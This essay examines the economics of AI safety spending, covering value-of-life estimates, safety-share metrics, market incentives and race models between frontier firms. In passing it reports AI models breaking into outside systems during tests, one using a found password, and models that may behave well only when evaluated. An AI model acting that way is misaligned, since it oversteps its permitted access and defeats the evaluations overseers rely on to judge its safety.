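In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asked how much it would be worth to society to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He started from what people already pay to avoid a risk of death.

Economists measure how much people value reducing their risk of death with the value of a statistical life. If workers accept $1,000 less pay a year to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them together give up $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. American estimates are around this level. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States' annual output per person of roughly $86,000.

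Spread over 10 to 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 to $10,000 a year, or about 6% to 12% of output per person. But this would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones therefore built a model in which spending can be more or less effective and has diminishing returns. In most of his scenarios, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP each year, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

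Quite a small reduction in risk would justify spending 1% of output, which is about $860 per person a year, or $8,600 over ten years. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.086 percentage points, for example from 1% to just over 0.91%. This simplified calculation ignores interest and economic growth, which Jones's model handles more carefully.

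He also compared AI with Covid-19. He estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. The comparison shows that a society can accept very large economic losses when it takes a danger seriously, but not that every part of the Covid response was worth its cost.

The calculation is weakest on the effectiveness of spending, because nobody knows whether another billion dollars of alignment research would lower the risk, or by how much. If no amount of money can change a 1% risk, the right amount to spend is zero. The size of the risk is also a matter of judgement. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about very small risks, so it may not apply to a risk a hundred times larger. But a calculation that ignores future generations leaves out much of what many people would consider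 bad about extinction.

Jones's result is for society as a whole and doesn't establish what share of its spending any firm should devote to safety. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, while Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion. Even if every frontier firm followed the one-third proposal, most of the money would have to come from governments or from output that society gave up by developing AI more slowly. The calculation does support the view that firms left to themselves will spend too little on safety, for the same reason Brundage gives for security.

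### Is a share the right target?

A firm can easily state what share of its resources goes to safety, but it can also easily inflate that share by relabelling instruction training as safety work or leaving product research out of the total. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team failed for simpler reasons, as it had no yearly schedule or agreed way of counting, and nobody outside the company could check it.

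A falling safety share can be a good sign. If more efficient detectors cut OpenAI's monitoring from 20% of its resources to 5%, its measured safety effort would shrink while its models remained just as well supervised. Or it could monitor much more of its work with the same resources. A firm whose models misbehaved often would need more investigations, which would raise its safety share. The share reflects both the size of the problem and the effort to solve it, as a hospital's spending on infections does.

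For research, it might be more useful to measure how often safety teams can't get the compute they need. The Superalignment researchers mainly complained that the company kept refusing their requests. A firm could publish the share of compute requests it grants to safety and capability teams, and how long each team waits. If the firm refused half of its safety researchers' requests, even 20% of its compute could be too little. A low share of the firm's compute would be less worrying if they got nearly everything they asked for, although they might learn to ask for less.

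A firm can also put safety work first in the queue without setting a fixed percentage. While many Astra workloads were paused in August 2026, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure environments first. The order mattered only because the firm had temporarily stopped other work, and such priority gives safety little protection once there is room for everything to run.

For monitoring and security, a required standard makes more sense than a minimum share of compute or money. A firm that has to monitor every risky run will spend whatever that takes, and it gains by finding cheaper ways to do it. Open-ended research can't be held to such a standard because nobody can specify in advance what it must discover. A minimum share can protect this research from losing resources to the next product, provided the firm states what the share is a percentage of and what counts toward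 it, and lets an outsider check the result.

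## Does safety work slow a firm down or help it sell?

A safety tax is whatever a firm gives up in capability, speed or money to make a system safer. The higher the tax, the less safety work a firm under commercial pressure will want to do. But some safety work also improves the product or prevents expensive failures, and a firm interested only in profit would do that work anyway. How much safety work is profitable depends mainly on who suffers from a failure and whether customers can tell a safer model from a less safe one.

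### What a firm gives up

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. Developers can limit the loss by mixing in ordinary useful examples, but then they have to pay for more training. Safeguards against misuse also block some harmless requests, so a few honest customers get no answer. Monitoring uses additional compute, which OpenAI puts at about a fifth of the compute for the work being monitored.

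Delay may be the most expensive part of safety work. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, a figure invented for illustration, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $780 million in lost sales. A late start to training would not necessarily delay the release by as much.

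The loss would be larger if customers moved to a competitor during the wait and stayed there. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

### When safety pays for itself

Those customers could also leave because a model was unreliable. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's view that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. He had reason to say this because he was selling such models, but it is plausible, since a company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices will prefer one that doesn't invent payments.

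Failures can also cost the developer money directly. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the company might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model already in use "at significant expense". Safety work that prevents such an expense could easily save more than it costs.

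### Who pays for a safer model?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates how much an industry that cares only about profit would invest in safety. In its economic model, one provider sells access to its AI model to at least two competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lead to fines or a worse reputation for the agency, but the provider loses nothing directly.

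The provider moves first, by choosing how many examples to use for safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents when there is almost no safety data. *N* is the effective number of safety examples, and *β* determines how quickly more examples reduce accidents. *N* equals *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the number of examples the agency adds and *n* is the number the provider used. The exponent *ρ*, which is between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's examples because they are less relevant to the agency's business.

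Suppose that *β* is 1 and *ρ* is ½, that accidents cost an agency a total of $100,000 divided by *N*, and that each example it adds costs $10. The hundredth example saves it $10.10 and the next only $9.90, so it wants *N* to be 100. If the provider has already used 625 examples, they count as 25 of the agency's own (the square root of 625), and the agency adds only 75 more. This saves the agency $250, so the provider can charge more for a safer model even if nobody ever blames the provider for an accident.

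But the provider receives only part of the $250. By the time it negotiates, it has already spent the money on safety, and the agency bargains for a share of the saving. The table assumes ten agencies, an even split and a cost to the provider of $1 per example. The numbers are invented, but they follow Tsoy's formulas for a provider that charges a flat subscription.

| | Most profitable for the provider | Most profitable for the provider and agencies together |
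|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples | 625 | 2,500 |
| Total saving for the ten agencies | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Provider's cost | $625 | $2,500 |
| Joint gain | $1,875 | $2,500 |
| Provider's gain (half the saving, minus its cost) | $625 | $0 |
| Examples each agency adds | 75 | 50 |
| Effective examples in total | 100 | 100 |

The provider stops at 625 examples, although 2,500 would be better for the industry as a whole. Stopping early wastes money in this case but does not make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. When the agencies add nothing, the final level of safety depends on the provider alone and can suffer. Frontier firms may be closer to this second case, since most of their customers cannot do much safety training themselves.

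Competition among the agencies has opposing effects on their investment in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Each therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of its gain is a competitor's loss. But when there are more competitors, each has fewer sales and so less reason to invest. The provider gains from having more customers, because one round of safety training serves them all.

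If the agencies are numerous and similar enough, they even invest more in safety than would be best for the industry and its consumers combined. But this comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. If a traveller loses $2,000 because of a chatbot's bad advice, the comparison includes only what the accident costs the agency. Including the traveller's loss would weaken the case that the agencies spend too much on safety.

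Some of Tsoy's other assumptions also make safety look more profitable than it may be for a frontier firm. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the AI model less useful, because it only brings the model closer to the balance of safety and usefulness that costs the agencies least. Tsoy also assumes that there is only one provider, so it can take its time without a competitor releasing something better, and that everyone knows how many accidents to expect. Who is liable for accidents seems to matter less, since Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is liable.

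The most important limit of Tsoy's analysis is that it expressly excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy assumes that accidents become predictably rarer as the training data grows, an assumption that suits rude replies and bad advice. The analysis is also purely theoretical, so it explains how a market could reward safety but not how much any real firm earns from it.

### Failures that customers cannot see

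In the usual legal sense, a product accident harms a firm's customers, while a non-product accident harms other people. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets, together with the courts, already give firms considerable reason to prevent product accidents and small risks, but do much less to prevent catastrophic non-product accidents.

Safety work is easier to sell when it prevents frequent failures, because customers can notice those by using the product. If one model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and another in 2, a business that gives each of them 10,000 tasks will see about 10 mistakes from the first and 20 from the second. The business can then pay more for the better model. But if a model does something disastrous once in 100 million tasks, a business that gives it a million tasks has only a 1% chance of seeing this happen.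 A developer that halved that risk could hardly prove it to customers, and would find it even harder to charge for the improvement.

Another reason is that a firm can lose only what it has, however much damage it does, and nobody could sue it after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Anthropic was worth about $1.42 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. Suppose one of its models had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $14.2 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be $14.2 billion a year, but shareholders would bear at most a tenth of it, or $1.42 billion. A safeguard that removed the danger for $3 billion a year would therefore cost shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would save society far more than $3 billion.

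A disaster at one firm would also hurt the others. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged trust in the whole nuclear industry. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm its business through a public backlash and new regulation, even if its own models had nothing to do with it. A firm that prevents such an incident therefore protects its competitors too, without being paid for it.

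Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would lose money if any of them caused a disaster, so it would have reason to inspect them all. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal is meant to address the limit on what a developer can pay, but an insurer's money can run out too, so it is more promising for a disaster that costs $100 billion than for one that ends civilisation.

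### Instruction following, misuse filters and loss of control

Customers reward instruction following most clearly, because they suffer when it fails and usually notice quickly. The developer who writes Tech Trenches went back to an older version of Claude when Opus 4.6 stopped following instructions within weeks. Mowshowitz thinks customers' dislike of several Anthropic models contributed to the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, though he also mentions a strong competing model from OpenAI and possible seasonal effects. Revenue grew by 47% that quarter, down from about 147% in the second. Even a firm indifferent to safety would want to fix a problem that might contribute to such a slowdown.

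Misuse filters bring in less money because most of the people they protect aren't paying customers. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, and a filter catches 99% of these but also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. If the firm loosened the filter to catch 90% of dangerous requests and block only 0.1% of harmless ones, it would wrongly turn customers away about 4,000 fewer times, but ten dangerous requests would get through instead of one.

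Competition could push firms to loosen their models' restrictions. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much more careful about dangerous questions. She asks whether the firms will reconsider some of those restrictions as they face competition from Chinese open models that are likely to answer anything. She gives no example of a firm that has done so.

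A firm that fears lawsuits or new laws has some reason to keep the stricter filter. It also has a strong reason to make the filter more accurate, because it could then turn away fewer customers without helping more criminals. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. In that situation, work on the classifiers lets the company sell the models sooner.

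Customers give the least support to research on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A failure could harm everyone, most customers have never experienced one, and competitors can use any results the firm publishes. Even the firm may not know how well its methods work. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's warning that models may notice when the company is evaluating them, which limits how well it can assess their safety. A model that behaves well only during tests would look as good to a customer as one that is safe.

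The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 made part of this danger commercially important. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question about misbehaving models was whether the companies could "scale". Investors who think like this give firms a reason to prevent further embarrassing incidents, but the cheapest way to prevent them may do little about the underlying problem.

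Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes tests in which four Anthropic models reached real computer systems because a testing partner had left the internet connection on. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of an outside system. Anthropic can prevent a repeat by making sure testers disconnect the internet. That is worth doing and easy, but it doesn't change what the model will try when it has a connection. Customers and investors would see fewer incidents whether the firm fixed the test setup or the model's behavior, so they give it much less reason to do the harder research needed to fix the behavior.

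### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns about both too much safety work and too little. It said that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to the Hindustan Times. It also said that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its capability gains, Tech Trenches reports. But Boston 25 News quotes a warning that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. None of these reports gives the size or probability of any of the losses.

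Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a great many risks. But Anthropic's list is unusually long, filling 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with 14% in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear but said it believed the market would reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. Both can be true if customers pay for little beyond the reliability they can observe. Anthropic made a stronger commercial case for capability. According to Mowshowitz, the company claims that it will lose to its competitors if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

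### The shares on the day of the delay

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would delay training its next model. They were up about 7% that morning, according to Tech Trenches, and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A supporter of the delay could take this as proof that investors value safety.

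The rise may instead have come from index funds buying the shares, because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, whatever they think of the company's plans. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported the addition in advance, so other investors could have bought earlier, and the effect on the day itself is uncertain. Joining an index does not guarantee a rise, and SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

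*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* mentions two further possible causes, speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. Part of the news about the delay was also old, since Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus a postponement of more than a month. The shares were also volatile, and had risen 24% before the announcement, from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to $91.88 two days later. On a later day, when the company was planning a laboratory in India, they rose as much as 7.3%, according to cash.ch's *Anthropic plant KI-Labor*.

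The rise suggests that investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but it can't show whether they expected it to cost or earn the company money, because the likely amounts are too small. Losing the $780 million of sales in the earlier example would reduce Anthropic's pre-announcement market value by about 0.06%, or roughly six cents a share, whereas the shares rose by $14.57 that day.

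## Why does competition push firms towards speed?

Even if a firm's investors accept a delay, its competitors may use the delay to get ahead. Every firm may want the whole industry to be more careful and still gain by being a little less careful than the others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) called this a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, because all the firms would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. By cooperation they meant keeping up an acceptable level of work on safety, security and social effects, so firms can cooperate and still compete to build the best model. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

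Collective action problems can benefit the public. In a price war, every shop would rather charge more, but customers gain because the shops don't manage to agree. A race to cut safety, however, harms customers and bystanders as well as the firms. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they don't cut their safety work to nothing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize drug companies for their failures, and they judged those pressures weaker in AI.

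### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

How hard the problem is to solve depends largely on what a firm gains by racing while its rival is careful. The payoffs below could describe two firms, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use them to illustrate a view about states that they later reject. Each cell gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
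| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by being careful. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it, because even a firm that was certain its rival would be careful would race.

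Now suppose that a firm racing alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, because it is likely to cause an accident that costs it customers. Being careful is now the best reply to a careful rival, while racing is still the best reply to a racing one. This is a coordination game, in which each firm has to guess what the other will do. According to Askell and colleagues, a firm should be careful if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

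Here *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful. The firm gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone races and *d* if both race. With payoffs of 3, 0, 2.5 and 2, being careful is the better choice only if the firm is more than 80% sure that its rival will be careful too. If mutual racing were so dangerous that each firm expected only 0.5 from it, the threshold would fall to 50%. Cooperation becomes more likely when *p*, *a* or *b* rises, or when *c* or *d* falls.

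Public statements by heads of firms don't settle whether the firms are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both answers fit either game, because in both games each player prefers mutual care to mutual racing. It would be more revealing to ask whether a firm would stay paused if it could secretly resume while the others waited.

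Real firms also compete repeatedly. A firm that cheats may face retaliation later, which can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a coordination game. Retaliation requires rivals to recognise cheating, and Askell and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to tell whether a firm is keeping a vague promise. They also warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once, because it would leave little time for retaliation.

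Their argument assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable. They concede that this may be wrong, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If a firm loses little by releasing six months later, it has little reason to cut its safety work to release sooner.

### How a small lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much safety several teams would give up in a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

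A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can let it win. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the other team. Or the other team can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, which is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Overtaking pays if

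*s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *Δ* / *e*

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it raises its safety to the point where overtaking would start to pay, and no further:

*s* = the smaller of 1 and *Δ* / *e*

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, which holds for any number of teams because the leader only has to hold off the runner-up. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the rule gives the leader a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up then gets a payoff of 0.3 whether it overtakes or holds back. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the runner-up would get 0.5 by overtaking and only 0.4 by holding back, so it would overtake. The table gives the probability of disaster for other cases.

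| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

A lead of 0.3 means the runner-up would have to give up three tenths of full safety to catch up. When neither team has a lead, each can win by being slightly less safe than the other, so both cut precautions until none are left and disaster is certain, however little enmity there is between them.

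Real firms are unlikely to go that far, because the result assumes a race that happens once, has a single winner and lets a team trade safety for speed at a fixed rate. It is more plausible that a firm's caution depends on how close its nearest rival is, as well as on how much it cares about safety.

### More information and more teams

The teams choose differently if they know less. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with taking risks. The table applies their formulas with a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1.

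| What each team knows | Probability of disaster, two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. A runner-up that knows it is close behind can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up to overtake the leader, and the leader has to respond. When enmity is low, the last two rows can swap places, but complete ignorance is always safest.

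Adding teams usually raises the danger, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by gambling with safety. One exception is when teams know only their own capability. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams gamble and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

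### Keeping up with safety

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to each other. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh relaxed this restriction in two 2026 papers. In one of them, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. This setup resembles Carlsmith's picture of a capability frontier and a safety range.

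At top speed a firm's own development raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's development lowers it at rate *β*, which is smaller. If both firms always develop at top speed, they are racing. If they stay level with the threshold, they are pacing. Which of these is stable depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*) × *α*

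The cutoffs are easiest to understand if the danger is the same at every distance above the threshold. The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm loses if both slow down from top speed to the speed of safety. If the yearly danger is smaller than that, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm slightly ahead loses if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If the yearly danger is larger than that, the leading firm earns more by slowing down, even though its rival will catch up.

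For an invented example, let *α* be 20% a year, *β* 10% and *g* one half.

| Yearly rate of disaster above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

In the top row, the firms have no collective action problem. Both prefer the race, so an agreement between them would not slow it. Outsiders might want them to slow down, but Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits, so outsiders' losses don't affect the firms' choices. A firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would start pacing itself at a lower level of danger.

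In the middle row, the outcome depends on what a firm expects its rival to do. In one numerical example, a firm slightly ahead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If it expects the rival to race forever, slowing down first is worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so it races for a gain of about 1.5%. If it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level, slowing down leads to permanent safety and is worth more than racing.

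Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by slowing to match it. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the invented example, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%. But if the leader is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up. Great danger can therefore keep firms close to the threshold without bringing them back once they are well past it. The paper's parameters are illustrations, and nobody has fitted these cutoffs to real firms.

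### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing works partly because each firm expects its rival to notice if it speeds up. In a variant of the same model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new AI model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag of length *L*. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before anyone responds. If the lag is one year and *g* is one half, the lead equals six months of development at top speed.

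If the danger is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any lag. If it is between the cutoffs, and never rises above the upper one however far ahead the firms get, there is a longest lag, *L*\*, at which cheating earns exactly as much as pacing. In the invented example, with a discount rate of 12% a year, the longest lag is about 3 months if the danger is 5.1% a year, 17 months if it is 5.5% and 3 years if it is 6%. Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Mutual racing also remains a possible equilibrium with any lag, even at high levels of danger, though under a weaker definition of equilibrium than the one used for the table above.

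*Racing to Ruin* models two firms in a race where a firm that stops can never start again and the danger comes only from further development. Both firms should stop once another month of development would add more risk of disaster, in percentage terms, than it would add to profits. If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, the race never goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. The race also lasts at least until the point where a firm without competitors would have stopped.

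Slow detection can undo this result. If a firm expects to learn much too late that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in this model. With faster detection they stop, but somewhat late, because each would prefer to stop second. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop.

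These results and the 2013 finding that information makes races more dangerous mostly concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues studied information about how capable the teams are, in a race where nobody can respond. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study information about what a rival is doing, which lets a firm reward restraint and punish cheating. A firm may therefore intensify the race by announcing how far ahead its newest model is, and may calm it by letting rivals verify that it has stopped training.

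### How much of the race is about the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) asks why firms race as fast as they do. His model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides what share of its compute to use for capability research. Arriving earlier improves a firm's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of every firm.

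Delay has some value in this model because safety research gets more time. Gan uses *V* for the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the danger added up over the whole period. A racing firm accepts the month only if

*V* ≥ *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of firms, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values money that arrives a month later. *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. Under a rule that set one research share for all firms to maximise their joint value, firms would accept the month if *V* were at least *r*. The right-hand side of the formula has three parts.

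| Part | Formula | Gan's baseline, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25% |
| Harm to the other firms | (*N* − 1) × *r* | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π* | 7.5% |
| Total | | about 8.3% |

Each of the three firms bears only a third of the danger it adds, and the other two bear the rest. This split leaves out harm to the public, so even the common rule may be too fast for society. The next table gives results for different cases.

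| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms, speed earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all firms | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two firms race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four firms race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The share of the added risk that the contest explains depends on whether Gan removes it first or second. Removing it first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from a common rule, or about 91%. If Gan first makes each firm count all the danger it adds, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The shares differ because the two forces multiply each other, since a firm that ignores two thirds of the danger will take more risks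 for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65% of the gap.

The baseline's assumptions also determine much of the result. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing firms use half their compute for capability research and solved for the *κ* that would make them do so, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two parts don't. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average contribution drops to 44%. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes firms choose to use half their compute this way. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those estimates aren't for a takeoff at full speed.

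As more firms compete, a month of delay must bring a greater benefit to be worthwhile for any one of them, because each firm bears less of the danger it adds and can take the prize from more rivals. This calculation divides a fixed total danger among the firms. If each new firm adds its own danger instead, each firm's research share can fall as more join, but total risk still rises across the range Gan calculated, from one firm to five.

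If every firm published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to consider the danger its research added to everyone's models. Gan finds that firms would then slow down to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, firms publish late and leave much out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan's model omits. Full and immediate publication would also conflict with security experts' advice to protect research secrets.

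### How well do the models fit the industry?

In the 2013 model, the danger is greater when leads are small, as they are between the top American firms, and Askell and colleagues agree that cooperation is harder when the front-runners are close. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests, however, that a leader considering slowing down has less to give up when its rival is just behind. Small leads could therefore make each firm more nervous but also make an agreement easier to accept.

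Small leads also suggest that rivals can catch up, which weakens the assumption of a single winner. Gan's contest allows for this, since at his value of *κ* a three-month head start over two level rivals raises a firm's chance of the prize only from 33% to about 38%, and a one-year head start raises it to 55%. If customers switch easily to the next good model, even these figures may be too high.

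None of the models includes a firm that runs out of money. In a podcast episode, 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, describes how a company that holds back may lose customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals with better AI models. These losses can compound, since a firm with less revenue can rent fewer chips for its next model. A firm that is careful alone then loses more than some short-term profit, which brings the situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

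Investor pressure may also make firms less patient than Gan assumes. He uses a discount rate of 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year, which is low for a young company that depends on outside capital. At 12% a year, discounting and harm to other firms would together account for 3 of the roughly 8.3 percentage points, and the contest's share of the gap between a racing firm's hurdle and the common rule's would fall from 94% to about 72%.

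The rising-threshold model handles fast growth poorly because it lets profits grow at a constant rate forever. Fudenberg and Koh therefore have to assume that the discount rate is higher than the growth rate when both firms race. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, which is faster than any reasonable discount rate. If the model applied for a short time at such growth rates, its cutoffs would be extremely high, and firms that cared only about profit would race despite enormous danger. Growth can't continue like this, so the long-run cutoffs must be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

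Firms keep strong AI models to themselves for a while, as the model with a lag assumes. Rivals can still learn of an AI model before its general release, as they could with Anthropic's Mythos models, which selected partners used first. The assumption that hidden models create no danger until release fits the evidence less well, because OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If hidden models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret takes on more risk immediately, which makes cheating less attractive.

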